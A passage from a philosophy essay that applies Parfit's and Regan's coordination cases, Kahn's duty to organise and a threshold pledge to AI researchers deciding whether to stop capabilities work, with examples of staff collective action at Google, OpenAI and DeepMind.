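Parfit's 1988 draft, in which he gave up appealing to what groups together do, contains two small tables that help to explain the result. Suppose that Ana and one colleague each have to choose between carrying on and refusing, and that the best outcome needs both to refuse. In what Parfit calls a flat valley, refusing alone changes nothing:

| | Colleague carries on | Colleague refuses |
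|---|---|---|
| Ana carries on | Second-best | Second-best |
| Ana refuses | Second-best | Best |

If Ana refuses here, she can't make the outcome worse, and she makes it better if her colleague refuses too. Even the slightest chance of that is enough to favour refusing. The other table is Regan's case, after the philosopher Donald Regan, in which refusing alone makes things worse:

| | Colleague carries on | Colleague refuses |
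|---|---|---|
| Ana carries on | Second-best | Bad |
| Ana refuses | Bad | Best |

When both carry on, they are at what Parfit calls a lower peak. The outcome would be better if both changed course, but worse if only one did. He compares individuals to rooks, which can move only along a row or a column. Only the two together can move diagonally, like a queen.

Regan used this case against act-consequentialism. If both carry on, each does the best he can given what the other does, so neither acts wrongly under the theory, although they miss the best outcome. A theory that required each person to do his part in the best pattern would avoid this problem, but following it would make things worse whenever the other person carried on. Parfit concludes, as he does about the two shooters, that they act wrongly together but not individually.

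A cost of refusing turns a flat valley into Regan's case. Parfit's example is voting when too few others will vote to secure the right result. Each extra voter then goes to some trouble for nothing, which makes the outcome slightly worse. We can work out how much this matters for Ana. Let G be how much better the best outcome is than the second-best, let c be the cost when one person refuses alone, and let p be the probability that her colleague refuses. If Ana refuses, the expected value is pG − (1 − p)c. If she carries on, it is −pc, because her colleague may be the one who refuses alone. Refusing is better when

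p > c/(G + 2c).

If G is 100 and there is no cost, any chance at all is enough. She needs a chance of about 1 per cent if the cost is 1, about 8 per cent if it is 10, and 25 per cent if it is 50.

Ana's lost salary probably matters little compared with a disaster. Being replaced by someone keener would matter much more, because her refusal would speed up the race, as George's would speed up the weapons research. If she expects such a successor, she is in Regan's case even if she cares nothing about money. She also has thousands of colleagues, not just one as in Regan's case. Suppose again that the disaster needs 4,000 of the 5,000 researchers, so that 1,001 refusals would prevent it. Her own refusal then makes the difference only if exactly 1,000 others refuse. A handful of resignations would cost those researchers their salaries and could speed up the race, without preventing the disaster.

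Parfit thinks that two act-consequentialists who both knew the payoffs would easily solve Regan's case, because the best outcome is unique and each would expect the other to aim for it. But when several outcomes tie for best, a slightly worse one can be easier to coordinate on. In one of his rescue examples, two people who can't communicate each choose among three plans. They save nine lives if both choose A, ten if both choose B or both choose C, and none if they choose differently. They should both choose A, because B and C are equally good and neither person can tell which the other would pick. Researchers who want to slow the race face a similar choice about what to demand. If some would stop work to get a pause and others to get outside testing, they might achieve more with a more modest demand that all of them already support.

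This reasoning works only among people who rank the outcomes the same way. A colleague who thinks AI will cure diseases and do little harm ranks the outcome in which everyone refuses as the worst in the table, so Ana can't count on him to refuse too, even if they both reason clearly.

### Persuading, organising and holding back

Under Parfit's principle C9, in *Reasons and Persons*, a person who sees that her group could do better together ought to try to persuade the others. The formula shows why this may matter more than her own refusal. If c is 10 and Ana thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that her colleague will refuse, she should carry on. But she can talk to her colleague before giving anything up, and if a few conversations raise that chance to 10 per cent, she should refuse.

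Pinkert requires people to be ready to do what is best if others act differently. His two factory owners fail this requirement because each would pollute even if the other stopped. Two researchers in Regan's case can meet it while both carry on, as long as each would refuse if the other did. They could go on like this for years without either learning that the other is ready to refuse, so their readiness does no good unless they make it known.

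Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, argues that people should respond mainly by organising when many of them produce a harm without coordinating. In her view, they have a duty to work towards institutions that prevent the harm reliably and share the burden fairly, adjusting what they do to what others are doing. That might mean joining a party, putting pressure on a government or founding a new organisation. A person who only holds back makes a sacrifice with no assurance that enough others will, whereas a government can decide what everyone must do and enforce it. Kahn adds a duty of restraint for when the harm is too close for institutions to prevent in time. She bases this duty on Nefsky's account of helping, so it applies only while the harm is still avoidable.

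Kahn also explains who should hold back. In one example, three chemicals, each harmless alone, react in a lake to produce a gas that kills six people. Twenty people release the first chemical, thirty the second and forty the third. Parfit's 1984 principle about the smallest group would pick out the twenty, because they are the fewest who could have prevented the deaths. Kahn objects that this is unfair to the twenty, since the other seventy contribute in much the same way, and that the plan fails if even one of the twenty disobeys. She would instead ask all ninety to stop.

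The gain in reliability is easy to estimate. Suppose that each person asked to stop does so with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the rest. If only the twenty are asked, the chance that all of them stop is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent. If all ninety are asked, the deaths are prevented when everyone stops releasing at least one of the chemicals, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − 0.95^20)(1 − 0.95^30)(1 − 0.95^40),

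or 56 per cent. Kahn is right that asking more people helps, but even with such conscientious people, restraint fails nearly half the time. This supports her preference for institutions.

In Ana's case, an institution could stop the race only if it covered companies in several countries. Kahn acknowledges that some harms cross borders and that no existing government has the authority to deal with them. She also leaves open whether the duty to organise falls mainly on contributors or on everyone who could help. If it falls on everyone, Ana has no special duty to organise, though her job gives her useful knowledge and colleagues to persuade.

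Neither duty settles how Ana should divide her time. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, argue that the strength of our reasons to join a collective effort should be proportional to the expected benefits of our contribution. They think that even people who prefer to appeal to virtue, fairness or participation should accept this. This proportionality explains why someone should spend more time helping to organise a union or lobbying for better policies than arguing with hostile strangers on social media.

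On the earlier estimate, Ana prevents 800 expected deaths for each year she stays out of capabilities research. Suppose she could instead spend a year of evenings organising her colleagues, and that this would raise the chance of an effective agreement between the companies by 1 in 1,000. If the agreement would lower the risk of a disaster that kills eight billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, she would save 0.001 × 0.001 × 8 billion = 8,000 expected lives. Organising would save more expected lives than resigning unless it raised the chance of an agreement by less than 1 in 10,000. These figures are guesses, and a failed campaign might make managers less willing to listen, but the example illustrates why Nye and colleagues want people to compare one joint effort with another, and not only with doing nothing. Ana might also be able to organise better from inside her company, which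 would be a reason to stay for a time.

### A pledge with a threshold

A conditional pledge could protect Ana from refusing alone. Suppose that she and some colleagues circulate a promise to stop capabilities work on a certain date if at least k researchers have signed by then. If fewer sign, nobody has promised anything. When Ana decides whether to sign, there are three possibilities:

- Fewer than k − 1 others sign. She keeps her job, and her signature has cost her nothing.
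- Exactly k − 1 others sign. Her signature binds all k of them.
- At least k others sign. The pledge binds them without her, and she becomes one more person who stops.

The pledge removes the worst feature of Regan's case, because nobody has to move first, but researchers may still be tempted to let others make the sacrifice. If k refusals are enough and k others have already signed, Ana would lose her salary by signing and prevent nothing. She would still have a reason to sign if each extra refusal slowed the race a little more, or if she doubted that all the others would keep their word.

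The threshold also has to be high enough to allow for broken promises and replacements. Suppose 1,001 refusals would prevent the disaster, but only 90 per cent of the signatories keep their promise and the companies replace half of those who stop. With a threshold of 1,001, about 901 people give up their work, but the industry ends up only about 450 researchers short and the disaster happens anyway. With a threshold of 2,400, about 2,160 stop, the companies replace 1,080 of them, and the remaining shortage of 1,080 is just enough. If the companies could replace everyone, no threshold would work unless the likely replacements signed too. If AI agents could do the work, signatures wouldn't help, because the companies would need only computers.

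The signatures should also be spread across companies. In the model of racing teams by Armstrong and colleagues, a pledge that binds mostly the leading company's staff would increase the danger by shrinking that company's lead. The organisers could avoid this by requiring a minimum number of signatures at every company. They could also ask somebody outside the industry to keep the names secret until the pledge takes effect, so that employers could not dismiss the first people to sign.

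### When AI staff have acted together

In 2018 about 4,000 of Google's roughly 85,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, its drone contract with the Pentagon. They asked Google to cancel it and to promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out work on weapons. So fewer than one employee in twenty changed what the company did. But they had solved the collective action problem only within Google. Whether or not Google filled the dozen empty posts, the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google also dropped its pledge on weapons.

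OpenAI's staff had far more power over their employer in November 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter in which they threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them, so even someone who left alone would have lost little. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The signatories stayed, so OpenAI never had to replace them, but it could hardly have replaced nine tenths of its staff at once. The episode is strong evidence that the replacement excuse can fail when employees act together. It did not advance caution, though, because the staff used their power to overrule a board that was supposed to be able to put the company's mission before its commercial interests.

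In spring 2025 about 300 of Google DeepMind's staff in London sought to join a trade union. They objected to Google dropping its pledge on weapons and to its work for the Israeli military. At least five people had resigned over these issues. Google did not restore the pledge that year. A union is closer than a letter to what Nye and colleagues recommend, because it lasts beyond one dispute and lets members act on a vote. But a union at one company can't stop a rival from taking a contract that the company gives up.

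Staff at Google and OpenAI tried to deal with that problem in February 2026. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of people at Google and dozens at OpenAI signed a joint letter urging their own companies to hold to the same limits. They warned that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. Anthropic refused the demand, and the government moved to stop using its models. Almost immediately, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said kept those limits. This case was more about whether a supplier could be replaced than whether the signers could, and another supplier was ready within days. If OpenAI's limits hold in practice, the letter's demand was still largely met, but if they don't, Anthropic's refusal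 mainly moved the work to a competitor.

The 1,171 AI employees who signed the July 2026 statement on slowing automated AI development asked the American government to act, which is the kind of organising that Kahn recommends. None of them promised to stop work, so the companies had nobody to replace. In Ana's imaginary industry, 1,171 people would be more than enough to prevent the disaster if they all stopped work and nobody took their places. But signing the statement shows only that a person wants governments to be able to slow the race. In a conditional pledge, he would also say whether he would give up his own job to slow it, and how many colleagues would have to join him first.
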